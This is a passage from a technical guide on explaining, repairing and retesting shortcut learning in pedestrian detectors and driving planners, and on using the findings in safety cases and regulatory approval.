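| Insertion, class score | 0.191 | 0.162 | 0.090 | 0.101 |
| Deletion, class score | 0.357 | 0.379 | 0.271 | 0.279 |
| Insertion, box position | 0.191 | 0.163 | 0.101 | 0.107 |
| Deletion, box position | 0.261 | 0.285 | 0.152 | 0.162 |

ODAM did better in six of the eight comparisons, although PIEDet's maps come directly from the values that determine the class. This is probably partly because those maps show where the match with the prototype occurred, not which pixels produced the matching features. The published maps also average the scores over all scales, while a single detection comes from one point at one scale. Because there is one map per class, two pedestrians in the same image get the same explanation, even if the detector relied on the body for one and the crossing for the other.

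### The Concept-Wrapper Network

The best-known test of built-in explanations in a real car concerns a planner, the part of an automated driving system that decides where the car should go next. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) developed the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Motional, a robotaxi company, and described it in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. *Nature* published the work in September 2026.

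The planner is a neural network that summarises camera and lidar data and outputs a trajectory, the path the car should follow. CW-Net sits in the middle of the planner and uses this summary to estimate the values of concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The last part of the planner has to use these values to compute the trajectory, and a display shows them to the person in the driver's seat.

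MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the training data contained 130 million driving scenes, each with several labelled concepts. The researchers also trained CW-Net to imitate the original planner's decisions. Tomov (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the resulting difference in driving performance was less than 1%. Tomov also says the tests used an earlier experimental planner with notable gaps, so its mistakes don't show how Motional's current cars drive.

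In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The safety driver assumed the cone was the reason, but when the researchers removed it, the car stopped again. The display indicated that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle ahead, although there was none.

Removing the cone was an intervention, and it disproved the driver's guess without any help from CW-Net. The display then provided a better guess, but it didn't show what in the scene had raised the value for "approaching stopped vehicle". Tomov attributes the raised value only to the planner's past training data. To find the cue, the researchers would have had to change other parts of the scene one at a time. They could also have tested the display by setting the concept to zero inside the planner. If the concept was the cause, the planner should have chosen to drive on.

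The cyclist test is closer to the problem of a correct detection made for the wrong reason. The car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver reasonably concluded that it was stopping for them. But the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and became more cautious around the cyclist.

Later analysis showed that the value was low because the experimental planner had no suitable input for cyclists. The car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner chose a trajectory that would have led to a collision. A separate, rule-based backup stopped the car when it got too close to the cyclist. Someone who recorded only whether the car stopped would have counted every run as a success for the planner.

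The low value could also have meant that CW-Net had failed to recognise a concept the planner was handling properly, so the researchers had to find out which system had applied the brakes. A reviewer should therefore record the planned trajectory and any action by the backup alongside the concept values.

Kenny and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people predict what a car will do. The 2024 version of the paper includes a study with 120 people. MIT News describes online studies that used situations recorded on Las Vegas roads, and says explanations significantly improved non-experts' predictions. This result supports using CW-Net to warn drivers, but it doesn't measure faithfulness. People could learn that the car tends to stop when a certain label appears, even if the label misdescribes the cause.

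### Whether the design guarantees a faithful explanation

MIT News quotes Kenny as calling CW-Net "causally faithful", and Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking. There is a good argument for the narrower claim that concept values are among the causes of the planner's decision, because the last part of the planner calculates the trajectory from them. A saliency map doesn't cause a detection, because a finished detector would return the same box without the map.

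The cyclist test shows why the claim has to be narrower. The car braked because of the backup, which didn't use CW-Net's concepts, so those concepts could explain the planner's trajectory but not everything the car did. Kenny and colleagues used a variant that ran in parallel with the planner in a case from a public road. Its concepts did not control the car, so the argument doesn't apply to that case.

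A wrapped planner that imitates the original can drive almost as well while making some decisions differently, or making the same ones for different reasons. The concepts explain the wrapped planner, so a company that tests with CW-Net and then sells cars with the original planner can't assume that the explanations still hold.

Even within the wrapped planner, a concept value can be wrong, as when the planner treats a parked trailer as a stopped vehicle. If the planner stopped because of that value, the explanation would still be faithful, but it would mislead a driver who took it as a description of the road. Reviewers can measure such errors by comparing the values with labels. They should do this separately for rare conditions, such as a cyclist at night, because accuracy over millions of ordinary scenes is weak evidence of accuracy in rare ones.

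A concept value may also carry information that its name doesn't mention. Suppose "close to cyclist" is 0.90 on dry roads and 0.80 on wet ones whenever a cyclist is near. A person would read both values as "yes", but the last part of the planner could learn to brake earlier at 0.80, so its decision would depend partly on whether the road is wet. One test is to round every concept value to 0 or 1 and check how much the trajectories change. A large change shows that the planner relies on more than the yes-or-no statement a person would read. It doesn't prove that a value carries unrelated information, since rounding also removes information about how close the cyclist is.

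Finally, the network can learn a shortcut for a concept too. If most cyclists in the training data ride in marked lanes, the network may estimate "close to cyclist" partly from the lane markings. The display would show the right reason, and the planner would use that value, but the system could still miss a cyclist on an unmarked road. Built-in concepts give a reviewer more to test inside the model, but the tests are still necessary. Every method for examining a detector's score also works on a concept's value. For example, the reviewer can hide the cyclist and keep the lane, or film the same cyclist with and without the markings.

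### Written reasons from driving models

Some newer planners, called vision-language-action models, take camera images and return both a driving decision and a written reason for it. For example, Alpamayo R1, a model with 10 billion parameters, might write that the car should slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking, and return a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. Such a sentence can express relations that a saliency map can't. But unlike the values in CW-Net, the sentence doesn't necessarily determine the path.

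*DriveAction* (2025) is a benchmark that tests such models with separate questions about what is in the scene, what it means and what the car should do. A model can get one kind of question right and another wrong. In navigation tasks, a model often chose the right action but did less well on the questions about the scene. When other road users were moving nearby, it tended to choose braking even if it couldn't identify the most dangerous one. In tasks about driving efficiently, it sometimes interpreted the scene correctly but still chose the wrong action. Questions about actions may be easier to guess, but a correct action isn't enough to show that the model identified the reason for it.

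Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, tested whether Alpamayo R1's reasons and paths change together. They ran the model on 1,996 recorded driving scenes, then altered the images in eight ways and ran it again. They counted a reason as changed if even one word differed. Measures of similar meaning were too lenient, because "keep distance to the lead vehicle" and "keep lane since the road is clear" scored above 0.85 for similarity.

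Over all 15,968 altered runs, the path changed by an average of 21.8 metres when the reason changed and 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. These distances appear to be the square root of the sum of the squared differences at all 64 points. If so, they correspond to about 2.7 and 0.5 metres per point. That is consistent with the model's average distance from the recorded path, which was 2.00 metres with clear images and 2.30 with the heaviest noise.

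The table gives results for six of the alterations. A "large" change means more than 5 metres on the combined measure, or roughly 0.6 metres per point. The last column is calculated from the published rates:

| Alteration | Reason changed | Large change in path | Large change in path, same reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 16.9% | 18.1% | 4.3% |
| Heavy fog | 33.8% | 47.3% | 18.9% |
| Darkness | 39.0% | 51.7% | 18.9% |
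| Glare | 31.9% | 34.7% | 9.4% |
| Mild noise | 18.1% | 18.8% | 4.0% |
| Heaviest noise | 52.7% | 70.6% | 25.9% |

In light fog, a change in the written reason was a fairly good sign that the path had changed. With the heaviest noise, the path changed clearly in about a quarter of all runs while the sentence stayed exactly the same. The written reason was therefore least useful when the images were worst. Readers could not detect this from the model's confidence, because it stated that the lane was clear with much the same confidence whether or not the images were damaged.

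Reasons could also change without much effect on driving accuracy. Darkness changed 39% of the reasons but increased the average distance from the recorded path by only 0.05 metres, an increase that could be due to chance. When the car was passing another vehicle, heavy noise changed 58.2% of the reasons and increased that distance by 0.14 metres.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that the link between reasons and paths is a correlation. Damage to the image could change both, even if neither affected the other. They also compared normal runs with runs in which the model could produce only one token (a word or part of a word) before choosing a path. Writing the full reason reduced the average error by 11.8%. This suggests that producing text helps, but the benefit might come from the extra computation and not from what the text says.

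Randomness could also explain part of the link. The model chooses its words partly at random. The researchers reset the random seed to the same value before each run, but a tiny change in the image can still change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and that may change the rest of the sentence. Running the unaltered images with several seeds would show how often the reason and the path change together when the scene stays the same.

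A more direct test would edit the reason, but not the image, before the model plans its path. If the original reason is "the vehicle ahead is braking," a tester could replace it with "the road is clear." If the path stays the same, that would suggest the model doesn't use that part of its explanation. If the path changes, the text affects the decision, and the tester should then remove the vehicle from the image to check whether the text depends on the image.

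## Repairing the detector and testing it again

If tests confirm that a pedestrian detector relies on crossing stripes when people's legs are hidden, developers can train it on new images, change how much each image counts in training, or penalise its reliance on the stripes. Overall accuracy may not show whether the repair worked, because the shortcut fails mainly in rare situations.

### Measuring each group separately

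Developers can sort the test cases into groups by class and cue and measure accuracy in each. The lowest result is the worst-group accuracy. In this invented example, the detector produces the same number of false positives per image before and after the repair:

| Group | Pedestrians | Found before | Found after |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a crossing, legs visible | 700 | 672 (96%) | 670 (96%) |
| On plain road, legs visible | 180 | 171 (95%) | 171 (95%) |
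| On a crossing, legs hidden | 100 | 91 (91%) | 88 (88%) |
| On plain road, legs hidden | 20 | 12 (60%) | 17 (85%) |
| All | 1,000 | 946 (94.6%) | 946 (94.6%) |

Overall recall stays the same, while recall in the worst group rises by 25 points, which is only five more people. Even if the repaired detector still found everyone in that group whom the old one had found, five changes in the same direction would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The developers should film many more people with hidden legs on plain roads before they call the repair a success.

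### Adding images that break the correlation

The most direct repair is to train on more people with hidden legs away from crossings. If such images are scarce, developers can make them. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* describes a method with three steps:

1. Train a small model to mark which patches of an image belong to the object. A few hundred labelled images are enough.
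2. Cut out the objects and fill the holes, which leaves a set of empty backgrounds.
3. Paste each object onto a randomly chosen background, varying its size, position and angle, and train the classifier on the results.

The masks should be large enough to cover the whole object. Including some background did little harm, but cutting off parts of the object lowered accuracy sharply. How the holes were filled mattered less, since filling them with the image's average colour lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two points.

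Pasting can put objects in unrealistic places, which is a bigger problem for a detector than for a classifier. A pedestrian's size in the image should match her distance, and her feet should touch the ground. Zlotnikov and colleagues trained a detector on images with swapped backgrounds, but most of its drop in performance on such images remained.

### Giving rare groups more weight

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a rare group has little influence. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead:

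min over θ of max over g of [(1/n_g) × Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + C/√n_g]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, g is a group, n_g is its number of training images, and ℓ is the loss on one image. The sum covers the images in the group, and C/√n_g gives small groups extra priority. Suppose 95% of the images show people on crossings. One model has a loss of 0.1 on these images and 1.2 on the rest, while another has losses of 0.2 and 0.4. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so it favors the first model, which averages 0.155 against the second's 0.21. Group DRO with C set to 0 minimizes the worst group's loss, so it favors the second model, whose worst loss is 0.4 against the first's 1.2.

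Group DRO trains on all groups at every step and gives more weight to those with high losses. A large network can still memorise the few images in a rare group, which brings their loss close to zero without teaching the network anything general. Group DRO therefore needs strong regularisation, such as a penalty on large network weights, and training often has to stop early.

Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting, takes less computation than retraining the whole network. It assumes that the network already computes useful features of the object but gives the shortcut too much weight in its final layer. Developers freeze the other layers and retrain the final one on a set with equal numbers of images from each group. The smallest group limits the size of this set, which should consist of images the network wasn't trained on.

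Both methods require a group label for each image. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) describes a version of last-layer retraining that doesn't. It searches for features shared by held-out images of different classes that the model puts in the same class, then retrains the last layer so that those features alone no longer predict the right answer.

Group weighting and last-layer retraining also need examples that break the correlation. The background-swapping study tested this on Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water. Only 240 of its 4,795 training images show a bird on the "wrong" background. The table gives worst-group accuracy with and without those 240, and on the study's own synthetic vehicle benchmark:

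| Training | Waterbirds, all images | Waterbirds, without the 240 | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 33.4% | 9.5% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% | 4.8% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% | 9.2% |
| Background swapping | About 93% | 92.2% | 87.2% |

When the training data contained no counterexamples, Group DRO and last-layer retraining did worse than ordinary training on Waterbirds. General-purpose augmentation, which blended images and changed their colours, did not make up for the missing counterexamples either, and lowered the figure from 33.4% to 15.9%.

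### Using explanations in training

Developers can also add a penalty to the training loss whenever a saliency map has high values on forbidden regions. Another option is to use the explanations to create new training images. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, search each image for regions whose removal pushes a classifier towards a competing class. They weaken those regions with a mixture of blur, average colour and coarse image content, and train on both versions:

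L = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ × ℓ(f(x′), y)

where x′ is the altered image, y is the original label and λ sets the weight of the altered images. The aim is to make the classifier use the remaining evidence, so that it can recognise a swan by its wings when its head is hidden.

For one network, this raised accuracy on ImageNet from 71.4% to 77.1%, and on drawings and other renditions of the same kinds of object from 31.6% to 49.7%. For ResNet-101, accuracy stayed at about 79% on ImageNet and rose by only 1.6 points on renditions. The quality of the explanation made a difference, since choosing the regions with a version of Grad-CAM lowered accuracy on a 100-class subset from 89.5% to 89.1%. But most of the 18-point gain on renditions came from the mixed fill. Using the same fill on random regions would show how much the explanations contributed.

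This method doesn't target a known shortcut and could strengthen one. It keeps an altered image only if the model still gives the right answer. If a pedestrian model relies on crossings, an image with most of the body blurred can pass that check, and training on it would teach the model to detect people by the crossing's stripes.

A few bad edits can do a lot of damage. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) simulated a simple linear classifier whose training data contained no noise and no counterexamples to a remaining shortcut. Among 1,000 training points, a single edit that changed the object but kept the old label reduced worst-group accuracy to zero. Regularisation restored some tolerance to such edits. Developers should still inspect a random sample of edited images before training on them.

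### A comparison of repair methods

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five methods on image classifiers under difficult conditions. They used five sources of images, each with a known shortcut:

- synthetic squares, with the brightness of the background as the shortcut;
- smiling faces, with the opacity of a watermark;
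- blond hair, with the person's sex;
- breast cancer in tissue samples, with a colour cast from the hospital;
- the growth stage of ovarian follicles, with their size.

They made two versions of each dataset except the last, for a total of nine tests. Each version had 800 training images and 200 validation images, and its rarest groups had eight images for training and two for validation.

Three of the methods use explanation techniques. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC first find a direction v in the network's features that separates images with the cue from images without it. P-ClArC removes that direction from the features, while RR-ClArC penalises the output's squared sensitivity to it, (∇f · v)². Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters images until the classifier's prediction changes. If a teacher judges that the true class has not changed, CFKD adds the altered image to the training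 data with its original label.

The accuracies below are averages over the nine tests, calculated from the published results. Methods that need labels had the true ones:

| Method | What it needs to know | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | Nothing | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | Groups, for a balanced set | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | Groups, for all images | 71.3% | 48.4% |
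| P-ClArC | Presence of the cue, for a sample | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | Presence of the cue, for a sample | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | True class of each altered image | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest average accuracy across groups in six of the nine tests. However, it used a model trained on balanced data as its teacher, in place of a human expert, which gave it a source of information that the other methods lacked. On one version of the tissue data, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, and the researchers couldn't find out why.

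Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images. Most tests provided only 32, which the network had usually memorised already. On the follicle data, with 93 images per group, it came second. Together with the Waterbirds results, this suggests the method is worth trying first when developers have plenty of unseen counterexamples.

Labels were a serious obstacle. When Delzer and Bender tried to get them by clustering saliency maps with SpRAy, they found no usable labels in four of the nine tests. In one rare group, only 20% of the labels were right. Choosing the best settings was also partly luck, because accuracy on two validation images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. This affected RR-ClArC, the most sensitive method, the most.

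All these classifiers had the same design and chose between two classes, with one intended shortcut at a time. Apart from the test by Zlotnikov and colleagues, the repair results here come from classifiers, so they don't show that the methods work on detectors. Adapting the methods takes care. For example, a street image can contain people from several groups, so Group DRO would have to weight individual objects instead of whole images.

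### How a repair can go wrong

After a repair, the model may rely on a second shortcut instead. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues tested repair methods on UrbanCars, a dataset they built for telling urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training images, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Many of the methods reduced reliance on one shortcut but increased reliance on the other. *Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning for Learning Robust Classifiers* (2024) reports a similar effect on photographs of faces, where the method made some initially weak shortcuts strong.

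Alavi's analysis shows that a group can get worse even if the model doesn't come to rely more on the second shortcut. In the linear model, each cue adds to the score when it agrees with the right answer and subtracts from it when it doesn't. Suppose the body counts for 2, a crossing for 1.5 and a pavement for 2.5, and the model finds a person if the total is above zero:

| Person's position | Before the repair | After removing reliance on crossings |
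|---|---|---|
| On a crossing, off the pavement | 2 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 1, found | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, missed |
| On plain road, off the pavement | 2 − 1.5 − 2.5 = −2, missed | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, missed |

The crossing had been making up for the missing pavement. Worst-group accuracy is zero before and after the repair, so it doesn't reveal the new failure. Alavi proves that in this model worst-group accuracy never falls as a repair covers more shortcuts, although accuracy on other groups can. Developers should therefore report accuracy for every group, including those in which only one cue is missing.

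A repair can also remove useful context. Training on random backgrounds makes a model ignore all surroundings, including a kerb that the developers listed as supporting evidence. P-ClArC can also remove useful context because it removes a cue for every class, and a road surface may be a shortcut for detecting pedestrians but reasonable support for detecting a distant car. In the invented example at the start of this section, the drop from 91% to 88% for half-hidden people on crossings may be due to lost context, and the developers have to decide whether to accept it.

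Training against saliency maps can also improve the maps without removing the shortcut. Suppose a detector's score is 1 / (1 + e^(−20(s − 0.5))), where s is the strength of the stripes from 0 to 1. With full stripes, the score is almost 1 and its gradient is about 0.001, so a penalty on the gradient is close to zero and a gradient map is nearly blank. Without stripes, the score is almost 0. The detector therefore depends completely on the stripes, but this only becomes visible when they are removed. P-ClArC can fail in a similar way if the layers before the projection keep training, because the network can learn to represent the cue in a direction that the projection doesn't remove.

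### Testing the repaired detector

The retest should use images and explanation methods that played no part in the repair. Alavi similarly requires that a statistical guarantee about a repaired model rest on data and an audit of the edits, neither of which was used in the search for shortcuts. Developers should set the retest images aside before they start, with enough people in every group to measure a change.

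The new images should also break the correlation in a different way. If the developers trained on pasted backgrounds, the detector may have learned to handle pasted edges, so they should film real people on plain roads. If they penalised gradients, they should paint over the stripes and explain the new detections with a method that hides parts of the image.

Besides the original shortcut, the retest should cover the other cues on the list of permitted evidence, half-hidden people in ordinary surroundings, and empty crossings. If the detector fails and the developers use the results to adjust the repair, the next retest needs new images, because the repair is now partly based on the old ones.

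## Using the findings in the decision to deploy

In safety engineering, the decision to deploy a detector after the retest usually rests on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Test and audit results can support or weaken that argument, so the safety case has to include the failures.

### How a result enters a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole vehicle, such as "this car poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians in this city by day". Developers break this claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. One smaller claim might be "the detector finds people whose legs are hidden, wherever they stand", with a film test as its evidence. Developers also state their assumptions, such as a clean camera lens, because the argument depends on them remaining true.

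In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) apply their method, AMLAS, to a road-sign detector. AMLAS has six stages for building a safety case: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. In the example, the images came from Germany but the car was meant for British roads, so developers had to find and remove signs that don't exist in Britain. The verification data has to be independent of the developers and should favour difficult but realistic cases.

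The example also includes an illustrative fog test. The detector meets its accuracy requirement until the simulated fog reaches a level of 0.5, which is acceptable if fog in normal use stays below that level. Developers would therefore have to show what visibility on a real road corresponds to 0.5.

Findings about shortcuts can be used at several of these stages. The list of permitted evidence becomes a set of requirements, and the data must include half-hidden people away from crossings. Occlusion and background tests belong to verification. Saliency maps are harder to place because they concern why the detector returned a box, and most claims in a safety case are about which boxes it returns.

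### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, deals with malfunctions. A detector that misses a pedestrian because there is no crossing has not malfunctioned in this sense, since it is working as trained. ISO 21448 covers such cases. It deals with risks from limitations in perception, decision-making or specification (*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, 2025).

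ISO 21448 also gives the clearest support for checking why a detection was correct. It recommends analysing whether a model's decisions rest on relevant data or on artefacts, according to *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024). Developers can use the result as a pass/fail criterion.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), extends both standards to AI. According to the August 2024 draft, AI is too varied and changes too fast for detailed requirements on every product, so developers should build an assurance argument for each project. An "informative" annex to the draft, which offers guidance but sets no requirements, covers saliency maps, checks on which features a model uses, and interpretable internal features.

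| Document | What it asks for | Place of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Analysis of risks from the system's limitations | Recommended |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | An assurance argument for the AI, including an analysis of possible errors and their causes | Saliency maps suggested in an annex |
| AMLAS | A safety case built in six stages | Optional, where interpretability matters for safety |

A developer could therefore follow all three documents without producing a saliency map. Ignoring a known shortcut would be harder to justify, because ISO 21448 covers this kind of limitation.

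### The UN and EU rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first global rules for automated driving. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum added identical requirements to two international agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals, but the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, has no such provision. A UN official expected the rules to take effect in January 2027.

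Manufacturers will need audited safety management, evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and continuous monitoring of its performance. They must also show that their test environments, including any virtual ones, are credible (UN News, 2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written shortly before the vote, says the standard requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must demonstrate this in a safety case, which the authorities review. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that, under the draft, authorities could ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests.

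None of these accounts mentions a duty to explain individual detections. The rules also exclude driver assistance, so they don't cover a pedestrian detector that only triggers emergency braking in an ordinary car. The session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) show that the working group has a mandate for another three years, so details may still change.

The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, similarly cover safety management, validation results and the reporting of data from vehicles in use. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, leaves cars mainly to this approval system. Under the act, the European Commission must consider the requirements for high-risk AI when it writes new vehicle rules, but those requirements don't apply directly to a pedestrian detector in a car. Developers should check for later amendments.

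### KI Absicherung

The German project KI Absicherung ("AI assurance"), which had 28 partners, set out to make the safety of AI in cars verifiable, with pedestrian detection as a main example. Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* describes the project's approach and identifies three obstacles: detectors that did not meet expectations such as finding more than 99% of pedestrians, metrics that average over all cases, and the lack of a logical safety argument.

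Fraunhofer proposes finding each detector's weak points and restricting the safety claim to conditions in which the detector works well enough. For example, the claim might cover only people between 50 and 250 centimetres tall, 3 to 50 metres away and less than half hidden. Developers then look for training data that covers this range, test the detector on rare and difficult cases, and add monitors that check its inputs and outputs while the car is driving.

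Narrowing the claim makes it easier to support, but some restrictions are easier to enforce than others. A company can keep its cars off the road at night but can't keep them away from people who are more than half hidden, because a child can step out from behind a van on any street. If the claim excludes that child, another part of the safety case has to cover her, for instance by showing that the car slows down beside parked vans. The article describes what such an argument needs but doesn't present a complete one.

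### Matching explanations to the evidence required

*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) examines which kinds of explanation could supply the evidence that safety standards call for. The researchers, all NVIDIA employees, derived 19 criteria from AMLAS, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262. The criteria cover seven stages: hazard identification (4 criteria), safety requirements (2), data management (3), model development (1), verification (2), monitoring during use (3) and incident investigation (4).

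They then scored six classes of method. SHAP, a popular way to estimate Shapley values, returns a ranked list of features. A structural causal model is a graph with arrows from causes to effects and an estimate of the size of each effect. For every criterion, the researchers judged whether a method's type of output could satisfy it fully, partly or not at all:

| Method | Output | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
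|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | Graph of causes and effects | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | Path from an outcome back to its causes | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | A changed input that would change the output | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | Ranked list of features | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Chain-of-causation trace | Reasons written by the driving model | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | Saliency map | 2 | 3 | 14 |

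To compare methods at each stage, the researchers gave 2 points for full satisfaction, 1 for partial and 0 for none. The gap is the best score among the two causal methods minus the best score among the other four, divided by the maximum possible score.

Hazard identification has four criteria and a maximum score of 8. A method's output must contain a directed chain from an input condition to dangerous behaviour, give the size of the effect, control for confounding factors and list the triggering conditions. A structural causal model scores 8 and the best non-causal method, counterfactual explanation, scores 3, a gap of 62.5% of the maximum. The gap is 50% for both data management and incident investigation. At the other four stages, the causal methods do no better than the best alternative.

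Priyadershi and colleagues conclude that causal methods are necessary wherever the gap is at least 30%, as it is at these three stages. Changing any single score by one step doesn't alter that conclusion. However, they assigned the scores themselves, and they plan to have outside raters check them.

The result also depends on how Priyadershi and colleagues read the standards. Where a standard calls for causes, they follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl and require evidence about what would happen if someone changed a condition. An engineer could read "cause" more loosely, as a well-reasoned account of a failure. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less.

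The rubric's most important limitation is that it scores the type of output, not whether the output is correct. A causal graph with every arrow wrong would still get full marks for containing a directed chain. The researchers' own experiment shows why this matters. They disturbed 1,996 recorded driving clips in seven ways and fitted a causal model to the results. At the strictest statistical setting, the model linked only brightness, darkness and random noise to changes in the car's planned path, and missed fog, motion blur, rain and a blocked sensor. A looser setting recovered fog, but no setting they tried recovered the other three.

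A simple comparison of the clean and disturbed clips showed effects for all seven. Priyadershi and colleagues treat this comparison as correlational, but it is closer to an experiment because they applied the disturbances themselves. A similar test would be to paint over a crossing and count how many pedestrians the detector then misses. The rubric has no column for such direct experiments, although they can measure the size of an effect without a causal graph.

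In one clip, extra brightness moved the planned path by 32 metres. SHAP ranked brightness eighth among the possible causes, and the causal model's learned diagnosis was a symptom instead of the cause. Over the whole experiment, diagnosing the cause from its effects was right 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for always guessing the most common cause.

### What explanations are worth before release

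Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts on explainable AI and certification in early 2024. The participants came from the researchers' own networks in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, so the study shows the range of opinion but not how common each view is. Some expected explanations to play only a minor role in certification. Others, especially those who had used explanations successfully, wanted certification to include them.

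The best argument for requiring explanations is that certification exists to prevent harmful defects, and explanations have revealed defects that ordinary testing missed, such as the reliance on a copyright tag in the horse photographs. If explanations remain optional, companies may not pay for them, as several interviewees said that explanations often did not seem worth the cost.

However, certifiers would then have to judge evidence that may be wrong. Two interviewees pointed out that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard and generally assume that the evidence is correct. A saliency map can be wrong even when everyone is honest, and a dishonest company can manipulate one. Nearly all the interviewees also doubted that explainability can be measured, at least without user studies. A rule that only required saliency maps could therefore reward companies for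 producing attractive ones.

The opposite view is that explanations distract from large-scale performance testing. Studying explanation maps takes time that could be spent filming more pedestrians, and recall on a new street directly measures an important result, the share of pedestrians detected. One expert suggested that certification may have to become more utilitarian and accept AI if it is expected to reduce deaths and injuries. On that view, a detector that saves lives should be allowed on the road even if no one can yet explain its detections.

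But a large test must still include the right cases. Another interviewee noted that software testers normally assume that one test case can represent a class of similar ones. With a neural network, it is hard to know which cases are similar. Suppose half-hidden people away from crossings make up 2% of the pedestrians in a test, and a shortcut lowers recall for them from 95% to 60%. Overall recall would fall by only 0.7 points, and nobody could trace that drop to the shortcut without measuring recall for that group separately.

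A middle position is that explanations are a tool for finding faults, which other tests must then confirm. This fits the successes the interviewees described, such as finding errors and checking whether a model behaves plausibly. More recently, Priyadershi and colleagues also write that correlational methods can help find possible triggers and prioritise investigations, as long as nobody treats their output as the main causal evidence. In their experiment, SHAP put the actual disturbance among its top five features in 52.9% of the matched cases where the written reasons hadn't changed. That rate is high enough to help decide what to test next but far too low to support a release.

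The weakness of this position is that finding nothing proves little, so developers still need the tests on hidden bodies and changed surroundings. But it is the best supported of the three, because a finding counts once an intervention confirms it, even if the map that suggested it is unreliable.

### An invented release record

Suppose a company wants to use a pedestrian detector on city streets by day, at up to 30 km/h. The record below identifies one version of the detector, including its weights, camera and confidence threshold. The developers set the limits before testing, and each result gives a one-sided 95% bound to allow for chance. A person counts as detected only if the detector reports them while the car can still stop.

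| Claim | Test | Result | Limit set in advance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds people in plain view | 3,000 people on streets not used in training | 2 missed; at most 0.21% | At most 0.3% missed | Pass |
| Finds people with hidden legs away from crossings | 400 people behind parked cars and low walls | 348 found (87%); at least 84% | At least 90% found | **Blocks release** |
| Doesn't report people on empty crossings | 1,000 empty crossings | 1 false detection; at most 0.47% | At most 1% | Pass |
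| Doesn't depend on ordinary dark clothing | 300 people, each filmed in dark and in reflective clothing | Recall 1.3 points lower in reflective clothing; at most 3.4 | At most 5 points lower | Pass |
| Correct detections rarely rest on forbidden cues | Random audit of 300, corrected for shortcuts that reviewers miss | None found; at most 2.2% | At most 3% | Pass, as supporting evidence only |

The limits here are invented. A real project should set them by analyzing what happens when the detector misses someone, including how much the car's other systems can compensate.

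The failed item blocks release by itself. The excellent result for people in plain view can't make up for it, because those are different people facing a different danger. The developers also can't lower the limit to 84% after seeing the results. If they believe 90% was a mistake, they should record the reason, have someone outside the team approve a new limit, and test the detector on new people.

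The audit in the last row is consistent with the failure. Suppose half-hidden people on crossings make up a tenth of all correct detections, and one in 15 of those detections depends on the crossing. A random sample of 300 correct detections would contain about two such cases, and reviewers who notice fewer than half of the shortcuts could easily miss both.

The company can repair the detector and repeat every test in the record with new images, or it can narrow its claim, for example to a car that drives at 15 km/h beside parked vehicles. The shorter stopping distance would give the detector more time to find someone, but the company would have to test the slower car before relying on that extra time.

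If a saliency map prompted the test of the crossings, the record should list it as the reason for the test, but the evidence for blocking release is the 52 people the detector missed.

### When a backup prevents the crash

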